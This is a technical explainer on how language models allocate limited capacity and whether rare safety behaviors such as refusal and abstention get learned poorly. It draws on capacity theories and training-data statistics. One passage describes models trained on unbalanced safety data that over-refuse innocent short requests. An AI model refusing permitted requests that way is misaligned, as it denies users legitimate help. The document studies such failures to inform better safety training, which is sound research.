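# How neural networks divide limited capacity among behaviors, and whether rare safety behaviors lose out

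## What model capacity is and what makes a safety behavior rare

A neural network's capacity is how much it can represent or store given its size. Capacity is finite and the text used to train language models is vast, so a model cannot learn everything in that text equally well. Developers want models to decline harmful requests (refusal) and to say "I don't know" instead of guessing (abstention), but few inputs may call for these safety behaviors. If training gives capacity to whatever lowers the average error most, a model that is otherwise very good could learn these behaviors poorly.

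### Parameters, loss and the stages of training

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and a language model has billions of them. A layer's width is how many numbers it outputs. In a language model of width 4,096, every layer represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a list of 4,096 numbers.

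A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With logarithms in base 2, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a token given a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about ten. Training lowers the average loss through many small steps. In each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, computes how changing each parameter would affect the loss (the gradient), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is the same for refusals as for any other text. If one example in twenty is a refusal, refusals supply roughly a twentieth of the terms in the average, though they can have a larger share of the influence on the parameters while the model still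 predicts them poorly.

Developers run this procedure in stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described these stages in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and intermediate saved copies of the model (checkpoints) along with the final model. The smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and academic documents. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens weighted toward math, code and question answering, and the second on 50 billion tokens with many long documents. After these stages, a model continues text well but makes a poor assistant.

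Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers, about 2.3 million pairs for Olmo 3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a request, a checking program or another model scores each one, and the update makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

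### Measuring capacity

The most literal measure of capacity is the number of bits a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, wrote short biographies of them in varied sentences, and trained models only on these biographies. Because the facts were random, they could calculate exactly how much information each one held; a university picked from a list of 300 holds a little over eight bits. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The models could also use the stored facts, for instance to answer a question about someone's birthday.

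A year later Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers measured memorization as the total information in a dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode the dataset with the trained model's help. As the datasets grew, memorization rose and then leveled off, and they took that plateau as the model's capacity. Storing the parameters at 32 bits apiece instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

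Why the gap? Mostly, it seems, because the two experiments count different things. Morris and colleagues credit the model with every bit of a meaningless string. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, while their models must also spend something on the English around the facts and on making them available to a question. Repetition may add to the difference. A model of 6.86 million parameters fills up at around 36,000 of the random strings, and a training run of the length that Morris and colleagues used would show it each of those strings more than 50,000 times, against 1,000 appearances for a biography. (Allen-Zhu and Li thought that training beyond 1,000 might not help further.)

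Neither figure holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement with random labels instead of strings and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the two better-known estimates and uses a range of 2 to 4, which is reasonable for factual knowledge in language models. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 to 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit of storage for every 500 to 900 tokens. Much of that text is repetitive or predictable, so the model loses less than the ratio suggests, but it clearly still has to leave out a lot.

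These figures apply to arbitrary facts, which a model can only store one by one. A refusal policy is more like a rule, and a rule that covers a million harmful requests need not take up a million times as much capacity as one request does. Bits per parameter therefore measure a model's total capacity but are little help in estimating how much of it refusal needs.

A second measure is based on the list of numbers inside a layer. A feature is some property of the input that the network tracks. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of one dimension of that list that the feature has to itself. These fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. When two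 overlapping features occur together, each distorts the network's reading of the other, which is called interference.

The remaining measure, effective parameters, is the size that a model trained on one task alone would need to match the shared model on that task. It does not describe the inside of the network. There is no fixed way to convert between the three measures. For example, a behavior could take up very few dimensions and still need a large model to decide correctly when to use it.

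### What "rare" can mean

In the simplest sense, a safety behavior is rare when the training data contains few examples of it, and anyone can count these examples for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues list three sources under "safety" in the model's post-training data.

| Olmo 3 training stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B (reasons at length before answering), SFT | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
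| Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Think, RL | no safety category | 104,869 | – |
| Instruct (answers directly), SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, RL | no safety category | 171,950 | – |

Four or five percent is small but not negligible. The main multilingual dataset in the Think mix is about the same size as the safety data. The safety share of tokens is probably lower, because answers to math problems include very long chains of reasoning.

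NVIDIA's mixtures lean further toward technical skills. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports about 135,000 safety samples for SFT, compared with 3.7 million in math (not counting proofs) and 3.5 million in competitive programming. That is fewer than two safety samples for every hundred math and programming samples. Two thirds of the safety samples are translations of an English set of 45,000, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The earlier *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety samples and 2 million in science.

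Such counts need careful interpretation. A dataset may be small because the behavior is easy to teach. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes setting each dataset's size by roughly how much data a model needs to reach its best performance on that task alone, then repeating the small datasets many more times than the large ones during training. Not every example in a safety dataset teaches refusal, either. NVIDIA's safety sets deliberately include harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing everything. Other data in the mixture can also teach the opposite behavior. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined the Olmo 3 post-training data and found several samples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests.

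The measures developers look at when choosing a data mixture also matter. Ettinger and colleagues tried adding up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base set. In their published comparison for the Instruct model, safety data lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because coding fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Instruction-following data hurt coding almost as much, so the effect is not unique to safety data. But none of the eight benchmarks measured safety, so the comparison could show the harm safety data did to other abilities but not how much it improved safety. The team still included safety data in the final mixture.

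A behavior is rare in use if few of the inputs a deployed model receives call for it. Such a behavior can still be common in training, because developers can include far more harmful requests than users send. The distinction between rarity in use and rarity in training matters most in pretraining, where the mix of text depends on what is on the web, and in later training on ordinary tasks, which may include no harmful requests.

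Finally, a behavior can be rare in the sense that it seldom earns a reward. In RL, the update depends on how far each answer's score is above or below the average for its group of answers to the same prompt. When every answer gets the same score, the differences are all zero, and Olmo's developers discard the group. If a model never refuses a certain kind of request, RL therefore has no refusal to strengthen, however highly the scorer would have scored one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a milder version of the problem. Safety is one of more than a dozen domains in its mixed RL stage, and as the number of domains grows, each contributes fewer samples to a batch and a weaker learning signal. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, including one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool results, and had the main model learn from them.

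However, a model can still do well on safety when few of its rewards are for safety. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 64.8 on its developers' safety tests after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after RL, and it reached 83.6 when they extended the RL run. The RL stage had no safety category, though some safety prompts may have entered through the general chat data, part of which came from an older mixture that contained them. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that a behavior improves only in proportion to its share of the rewards.

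### Three hypotheses

"Safety behaviors lose out" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

The model may never have learned the behavior. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, though they studied facts rather than refusals. They mixed synthetic biographies into web text. When the biographies made up a fifth of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. If a model had failed to learn refusal in the same way, it would fail even on requests that closely resembled its safety examples, tested immediately after it trained on them.

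The model may also have learned the refusal narrowly, attaching it to a surface feature of the examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes how easily this can happen. In its safety data, short requests such as "Write..." or "Explain..." were paired almost only with refusals until the researchers added harmless requests of the same form. A model trained on the unbalanced set could do well by refusing short commands. It would then refuse innocent ones (over-refusal) and perhaps miss a harmful request in a long story or another language. A tester can detect this by rewording a harmful request, then removing the harm from the original while otherwise keeping its wording.

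The last possibility is that the model learned the behavior properly and later training overwrote it. Testing this requires running the same requests on checkpoints from before and after the later training.

| Hypothesis | Familiar harmful requests, just after safety training | The same harms in new wording or languages, at the same point | Familiar requests, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
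| Never learned | fails | fails | fails |
| Learned narrowly | passes | fails | passes |
| Learned, then overwritten | passes | passes | fails |

Real models will not always fit into one row, since later training can also wear away a refusal that was narrow to begin with. A drop in refusals between checkpoints can have more than one cause. *Anatomy of Post-Training* found that results on standard safety benchmarks got worse through DPO on the Olmo 3 data, but those data included examples of complying with unsafe requests, so the model may have learned to comply from them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has a cleaner design. Its researchers put safety training before SFT and then fine-tune on 10,000 records, which in one version contain no safety prompts, only general instructions, conversation and school math. If refusals decline after that version, explicit training to comply with unsafe requests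 is a much less likely cause. Even then, the behavior may be dormant rather than gone. Training on a few new safety examples would help to tell, because quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of what it needed.

None of the three patterns, by itself, shows that the model lacked capacity. A model may fail to learn a refusal because the examples were too few or contradictory for a model of any size. To find out, researchers can train a larger model on the same data in the same order. If the failure shrinks as the model grows, capacity is a plausible cause. Otherwise, the data or the rewards are the next things to check.

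## Theory: how minimizing loss divides capacity

Several theories describe what a network too small for its training data should leave out or represent badly, assuming that training finds the weights with the lowest average loss. In all of them, the next unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the loss most, but they differ on what happens to everything that ranks too low. None has a term for the harm a mistake would do, so a refusal counts only by how much it lowers the loss.

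### The allocation rule

Scherlis and colleagues gave the rule its most general form. They consider a layer with D dimensions whose input contains many features. The layer represents feature i by a list of D numbers, the vector Wᵢ, and the capacity of that feature is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The product Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how much two vectors overlap, and it is zero when they are at right angles. The sum runs over all features, including i itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. Three features spaced evenly around a circle have 2/3 each, for a total of 2, which equals the number of dimensions in the plane. The total capacity cannot exceed D.

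Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. The best network then uses all D dimensions, and the only question is how to divide them. The marginal value of capacity for a feature is the fall in total loss from giving that feature a little more. If one feature has a higher marginal value than another, moving some capacity from the second to the first lowers the loss, so at the minimum no such move can be left. Scherlis and colleagues express this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for finding a minimum under a constraint. They minimize L + λ(ΣCᵢ − D), where L is the loss and λ acts as the price of capacity, set so that the capacities add up to D. Every feature then falls into one of three cases:

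- Ignored (Cᵢ = 0): even the first sliver of capacity would be worth no more than λ.
- Shared (Cᵢ between 0 and 1): the marginal value is exactly λ.
- Fully represented (Cᵢ = 1): the marginal value is still at or above λ, but the feature cannot use more than one dimension.

The rule equalizes the marginal value of capacity among the features that share dimensions. It does not divide capacity in proportion to importance, and a feature with some importance can get none. The paper's abstract could be misread on this point, because it describes the shared features as represented "in proportion to their impact on the loss".

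### A worked example

To derive numbers from the rule, Scherlis and colleagues chose a network simple enough to solve by hand. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i on a given input and vᵢ is its importance. The network must approximate y with fewer squaring neurons than features. When a neuron squares a mixture of two features, the result includes a cross term, x₁x₂, that is not in the target. This interference adds error only on inputs where both features are present.

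How often that happens depends on the kurtosis, k, which is the average fourth power of a feature whose variance is 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and features that are usually absent have a higher one. If a feature is zero on most inputs and evenly spread over a range on the rest, a kurtosis of 11 means it is present on about 16% of inputs.

If the network also chooses the best length for each vector, a feature with importance v and capacity C has a marginal value of

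2 · [(k − 1)v / ((k − 3)C + 2)]²

At k = 11, this is 50v² for a feature with no capacity and 2v² for one that already has a full dimension. The first small increment of capacity is therefore worth 25 times as much as the last.

| Importance | Marginal value at zero capacity | Marginal value at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

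A layer with two dimensions might have to represent three features with importances 1, 0.6 and 0.1. If the first two features have a dimension each, taking capacity for the third from the second would do less harm than taking it from the first. Each unit moved would still lose 0.72 and gain only 0.5, so the first two features keep a full dimension each and the third gets none. A split in proportion to importance would have given the third feature about 0.12 of a dimension.

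If the third feature's importance rises to 0.2, its first sliver of capacity is worth 2, well above the second feature's marginal value of 0.72, so capacity should move from the second feature to the third. As it does, the second feature's marginal value rises and the third's falls until both equal 0.89, when the three capacities are 1, 0.875 and 0.125. The first feature keeps its whole dimension because its marginal value is 2. The third feature is a third as important as the second but gets only a seventh as much capacity. The total loss is 0.33, down from 0.40 when the third feature is ignored, though the second feature becomes slightly less accurate.

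The network starts to represent the third feature when its importance reaches 0.12, since 50 × 0.12² is 0.72. Below that point, raising the importance doesn't change what the network represents, even if a developer more than doubles it from 0.05 to 0.11.

The entry point depends heavily on sparsity. In this example it is 1.2/(k − 1), where k is the kurtosis. At a kurtosis of 101, where each feature is present on about 2% of inputs, the third feature needs an importance of only 0.012 to receive any capacity, because features that rarely occur together can overlap while adding little to the loss. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing brings no benefit, and the network should give a full dimension to each of the two most important features and ignore the third.

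So sparse data, if anything, protects minor features. But every feature in this model is equally sparse, and v represents how much a feature matters rather than how often it occurs, so the example doesn't show what happens to a feature that is rarer than the others. It also describes the best possible network, which training may not find, although the small networks that Scherlis and colleagues trained came fairly close.

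### Facts as a knapsack problem

Gu and colleagues include frequency directly in their theory. They treat a fully trained language model as an ideal learner that can store M bits about the world and stores whichever bits lower its loss most. Training then becomes a knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable goods. If the goods can be cut into pieces, the best method is to take those with the highest value per unit of size first, until the bag is full.

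Storing one bit about a random fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so if the fact comes up in a fraction p of the data, the average loss falls by p bits. In a dataset of equally frequent facts, every stored bit lowers the loss by the same amount, so the loss falls linearly as capacity grows, until the model has stored everything. With web text, the first bits can go to common words and grammar, which help almost everywhere, and each later bit helps less.

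Suppose developers mix the two, with facts making up a share r of the training data (the mixing ratio) and web text the rest. Each bit of capacity used for facts then reduces the loss by r × p. Each bit used for web text reduces it by (1 − r) times the slope of the web-text loss curve, which is steep for a small model and shallow for a large one. As capacity grows, the ideal learner should put all of it into web text until another bit there would reduce the loss by only r × p. Beyond that size, every extra bit should go to facts until all of them are stored.

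The paper's main theorem expresses this with two model sizes. Up to the first, the model learns nothing about the facts. The second is larger by the total number of bits in the facts, and from that size on, the model has learned all of them.

The theorem explains how a model can fail to learn a dataset that it has plenty of room for. In the experiment where a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of its biographies, each biography contained about 46 bits of random attributes. For 320,000 people, that comes to about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what the model could store at 2 bits per parameter. According to the theory, the model had room for the biographies, but using it for web text lowered the loss more. Longer training would not change that, since the ideal learner has already learned all it can from the data.

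Gu and colleagues then assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, a constant plus A/M^α, as language-model losses usually do. The slope of this curve is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Setting it equal to the value of a fact gives the threshold frequency, which is how often a fact has to appear in the training data before a model of a given size learns it:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

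They measured an α of 0.283 on their web text. A model ten times larger should then have a threshold about 19 times lower (10 to the power 1.283), though their experiments gave a slightly smaller exponent. Equivalently, a fact ten times rarer needs a model about six times larger. The formula gives only ratios. The actual threshold also depends on A, and therefore on how much there is to learn in the rest of the data.

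The threshold applies to each fact separately, so a dataset's share of the training mixture can be misleading. If a dataset makes up 1% of the training data, each fact appears a thousand times as often when the dataset contains a thousand facts as when it contains a million. Similarly, if safety data makes up 5% of the examples, it could cover a few kinds of request many times or a great many kinds once or twice each.

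### Frequency times strength

Facts are an unusually uniform kind of knowledge. In most tasks, a few features account for much of the performance, and the rest add refinements. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) works out how models divide capacity in such tasks.

They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on T tokens, L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/T^β. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so no amount of data can bring a small model's loss below L₀ + A/N^α. If a larger model gets below that limit with a finite amount of data, it has learned something that the smaller one never would, though the formula does not identify what.

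To find out, Huang and colleagues analyzed a mixture of linear regression tasks that all pass through one shared layer. Each task makes up some fraction of the data, and each of its features has a strength, which is how much of the variation in the task's answers that feature explains. They proved that the best layer of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = task frequency × feature strength

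Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of both have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A layer of width four holds four features of the common task and none of the rare one. The rare task gets its first feature at width five and its second at width ten. A layer of width four trained on the rare task alone would capture about 87% of the variation in its answers, but minimizing the loss on this mixture uses all of the layer's capacity for the common task.

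A feature's utility is the product of its strength and its task's frequency. If a task makes up 1% of the data and depends on one feature of strength 1, that feature has a utility of 0.01. This is higher than the 0.005 utility of the tenth feature of a task that makes up half the data. A rare behavior can therefore still come early if a single feature accounts for most of it.

Under this ranking, a rare feature can displace a common one only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the layer. In the example, a rare feature with utility 0.05 can displace a common feature at 0.038 but not one at 0.059. If the rare feature's utility is too low, the network may still learn it briefly each time rare examples appear, but updates from the common tasks then erase it.

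Extra width also weakens this erasing. A task changes the weights only through the errors the network still makes on it. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined gradient from the common tasks shrinks as the errors on those tasks shrink. A wide network can reduce these errors to almost nothing, so what it has learned about the rare task survives until the next rare example.

The proof relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that different tasks use features at right angles to one another, so learning the common task does not help the network learn the rare one. The second is that each task has its own readout from the shared layer, so the network never has to identify which task an input belongs to. Huang and colleagues describe their account as one of several complementary explanations of why scale helps.

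### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a simpler picture in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, that it either has or lacks. In their model, the network learns the most often needed skills first, and the chance that a given prediction needs the nth most often needed skill is proportional to 1/n^(α+1). If each skill takes the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many skills, and the loss above its minimum falls as 1/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The smooth curves that researchers measure would then be averages over a huge number of small jumps.

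This model also implies a threshold. If the number of skills learned is proportional to N, the rarest skill learned has a frequency proportional to 1/N^(α+1). The formula has the same form as Gu and colleagues', but it comes from an assumption about how often skills are useful rather than from the slope of a loss curve. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. At that value, a model ten times larger would learn skills about 12 times rarer.

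For refusals, the most important assumption is that every skill needs the same number of parameters. By the knapsack logic, a skill that needs a tenth of the parameters is worth learning at a tenth of the frequency, so a network could learn a small skill well before its frequency rank would suggest. In the basic model, each prediction also depends on at most one skill. Michaud and colleagues checked this on individual tokens and found that the loss on most of them improved at several model sizes. They took this to mean that most predictions depend on several skills, which seems likely for refusals too.

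Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a partly overlapping team, disputed the Quantization Model's timing in *Physics of Skill Learning*. In that model, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so a skill needed a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. When the team trained a small network on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rare task took only about twice as long. The network began to improve quickly on the rare task just after it had finished learning the common one, which the team called the Domino effect.

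The cause is the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Some optimizers use only the sign of each weight's gradient, not its size. While the common task still has large errors, its gradient determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common task, the rare task's gradient determines the signs, and the network learns the rare task at full speed however rare it is. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves somewhere between these optimizers and plain gradient descent.

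The team's Resource model describes the handover with an equation in which each task's share of the progress is proportional to its frequency times the fraction of it left to learn. With frequencies of 90% and 10%, and ignoring a term for wasted effort, the common task initially gets 90% of the progress. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common task, it has learned 40% of the rare one, which now gets 87% of the progress. The Domino model is the extreme case, where frequencies differ so much that the network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each. If a skill's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the network finishes learning the hundredth skill 100 times as late as the first under the Domino model and 10,000 times as late under the Quantization Model.

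The two models differ much more in when skills are learned than in how they treat capacity. In both, each skill uses a fixed amount of the network, and the remaining skills go unlearned once the network is full. The timing matters when interpreting experiments, because a rare behavior that is missing partway through training may just be learned later. The Geometry model, a more detailed version, represents skills as random directions in the space of the weights. With up to 100 skills in ten dimensions, the network never learned some of them. It did worse than random guessing on a few, because learning the stronger skills moved the weights in the wrong direction for them.

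*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revised the Quantization Model by letting skills build on one another. In this version, a skill's priority is its demand (the fraction of examples that need it) divided by its conditional complexity (how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do). The paper gives the example of x⁸, which may be hard to learn directly, but which a network that can already square numbers can compute by squaring three times. A skill needed on 1% of examples would have the same priority as one needed on every example if its conditional complexity were 100 times lower.

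Networks do not always build on existing skills, though. In a small test, Minniti and colleagues varied how often composite tasks appeared in the training data relative to the simpler tasks they combine. When the composite tasks were five times as common, the network learned most of them before the simpler ones, apparently through direct shortcuts. The mix of tasks in the training data can therefore affect whether a network learns a skill in a reusable form.

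### Dropped or blurred

In most of these theories, the network lacks whatever ranks too low. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that this is only one of two outcomes. They trained a small network to compress a long list of features, some much more frequent than others, into a layer of width m and then reconstruct the list. They could get either outcome from the same data by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step.

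With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly the m most frequent features without overlap and ignored the rest, which Liu, Liu and Gore call weak superposition. The loss then depends on the total frequency of the ignored features, much as in the Quantization Model. When they reversed the weight decay so that it kept the vectors from shrinking, the network represented nearly all the features and let them overlap, which they call strong superposition. The squared overlap between two typical features is then about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

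Rare features still do worse under strong superposition. Only about m²/2 features can keep their overlaps close to the minimum. In the trained networks, these were the more frequent features, while the rarer ones had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The network still represents a rare feature to some extent but confuses it with others more often. As the network grows, the rare feature should gradually become more reliable, whereas the knapsack theory predicts a jump.

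To see which outcome describes real language models, Liu, Liu and Gore examined the output layers of four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss, minus a constant, fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

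This is good evidence that language models keep rare tokens, but tokens are probably an easy case. At a width of 4,096, m²/2 is about 8 million, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. Nobody knows how many abstract features a model needs, such as one that distinguishes a novelist's question about poison from a poisoner's. The theory also covers only how a model represents things, not the computation in the layers between input and output, where the model would do much of the work of judging a request.

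Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, combined superposition with an allocation rule. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance w of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which compares how much of the activity of its best neuron comes from that feature and how much from others. The network maximizes the sum of w × log(1 + s) over all features, subject to a limit on total isolation that grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The logarithm supplies the diminishing returns. Equalizing marginal values gives

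s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. With β = 2 and a cutoff at rank 100, the feature at rank 10 has an isolation score of 99, the one at rank 50 has a score of 3, and the one at rank 90 has about 0.2. Features past the cutoff are still in the network, but no neuron represents them cleanly.

Growth gives those features limited help, because the cutoff moves out only as the number of neurons to the power 1/β. With β = 2, a network with ten times as many neurons isolates about three times as many features. Much of the added capacity goes to making already isolated features cleaner. Dravid and colleagues tested this by counting neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, reasoning that such neurons mostly represent a single feature. In language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the count grew as the number of neurons to a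 power between 0.5 and 0.7. In larger models, these shared neurons also responded more to specialized text such as code and math. The results fit the theory, but a feature without its own neuron may still have a clean direction spread over many neurons, which this method would miss.

### Why a refusal may not behave like a fact

Each theory simplifies the problem in a way that suits facts or artificial tasks better than refusals.

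| Theory | What gets capacity first | What happens to the rest | Assumption that refusals may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal values in the quadratic model | features with the highest marginal value | shared or ignored | all features are independent and equally sparse |
| Knapsack theory | the most frequent facts, counted per bit | not stored | recognizing the context costs nothing |
| Utility ranking | features with the highest frequency × strength | common tasks erase them | tasks have no features in common |
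| Quantization Model | the most used skills | not learned | every skill costs the same |
| Domino model | the most used skills, one at a time | late or not learned | every skill costs the same, and none builds on another |
| Demand and complexity | skills with high demand that are easy to add | late or not learned | the network either has a skill or lacks it |
| Strong superposition | frequent features get the smallest overlaps | blurred | representation is the bottleneck, not computation |

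In the knapsack theory, a fact is a set of contexts that all have the same answer. Refusal could count as a single fact, with all harmful requests as its contexts and declining as its answer, which takes about one bit. Its frequency is then the total frequency of all harmful requests. If these make up 1% of the training data, the bit is worth 10,000 times as much as a bit about a fact that comes up in one example in a million. By this accounting, refusal should be among the first things a model learns.

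Gu and colleagues take the sets of contexts as given, so they count the capacity needed for the answers but not the capacity needed to recognize which set a context belongs to. This omission matters little for biographies, where the name in the question identifies the person. Harmful requests have no such label, and recognizing them could take far more capacity than deciding to decline.

However, a pretrained model may already have much of that capacity. Pretraining text includes crime reports, chemistry and arguments about right and wrong, so the model can probably recognize many harmful purposes before it sees any safety data. The knapsack theory rules out this kind of reuse by assuming that the facts and the web text share no information, and the utility ranking does so by keeping the tasks' features separate. The formula from Minniti and colleagues allows it, because the conditional complexity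 of refusal is low if the model already has features for harm. Demand for those features is also higher than it would be from refusals alone, since any text about harm may use them.

But a refusal rule that takes little capacity may also be crude. Suppose harmful requests make up 5% of the training examples, and a rule based on alarming words handles 95% of them correctly. The remaining mistakes affect only 0.25% of all examples, so a better rule can improve on harmful requests only by fixing those. If the data also includes harmless requests with alarming words, a better rule gains something there too. The harmful requests it still misses would be ones described in slang, buried in long documents or written in less common languages. Each kind of case has its own low frequency and may need its own piece of knowledge, such as the street name of a drug. The theory of stored facts could fit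 these cases quite well even if it fails for refusal as a whole, and the model would then seem to have learned refusal narrowly.

It is also unclear which frequency the formulas should use. The theories assume one mixture of data and a single training run that continues until the loss stops falling. Developers add most safety examples after pretraining, when the model has already divided its capacity under a very different mixture, so neither the share of refusals in pretraining text nor the 4 or 5% in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data is quite the right frequency. Reinforcement learning fits the theories even less well, because it raises a reward instead of lowering the loss on a fixed set of texts.

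Abstention violates another assumption of the knapsack theory, that the set of contexts is fixed in advance. A model should say "I don't know" to exactly the questions whose answers it has not stored. That set depends on how training divided the model's capacity, and it changes as the model grows.

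## Pretraining experiments with planted rare facts and tasks

The theories describe an ideal learner, and real training may fall well short of that ideal. Ordinary text is a poor test because counting how often a given skill comes up in trillions of tokens is very hard. Several groups have therefore planted material in the pretraining data at chosen frequencies, trained models of different sizes on the mixture, and checked which models learned the planted material.

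### Biographies in web text

Gu and colleagues mixed their synthetic biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters with the Pythia architecture. Each time a biography appeared, they shuffled its five sentences and chose a new template for each, so a model could not succeed by memorizing one passage. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact answer. Random guessing would score 0.44% on average.

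In one set of runs, biographies made up 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the data, and models of up to 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens. Recall of the 320,000 biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then climbed quickly to more than 60%. Recall began to climb at a smaller model size when biographies made up more of the data.

In another set, they kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the share. These are averages over three runs:

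| Biographies' share of the data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Gu and colleagues call this a phase transition, but here it looks more like a flat stretch followed by a steep ramp. A ramp is consistent with the knapsack theory, since a model just past the threshold has capacity for only some of the facts. The change was more abrupt in a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, where recall was near zero at a share of 30% and about 80% at a share of 40%. Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden, but the researchers saw a similar transition in the loss, which doesn't depend on exact matches. They also found thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those models were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens,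 respectively, with at most 20,000 biographies. These runs are therefore weaker evidence about what a fully trained large model leaves out.

Perhaps the models at low shares simply needed more time. The 70-million-parameter model that still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times is strong evidence against this. The 410-million-parameter model did no better at a 20% share after about 200 appearances. A further comparison, made with the smaller model, keeps the number of appearances the same and changes only the amount of web text around them:

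| Biographies' share | Total training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |

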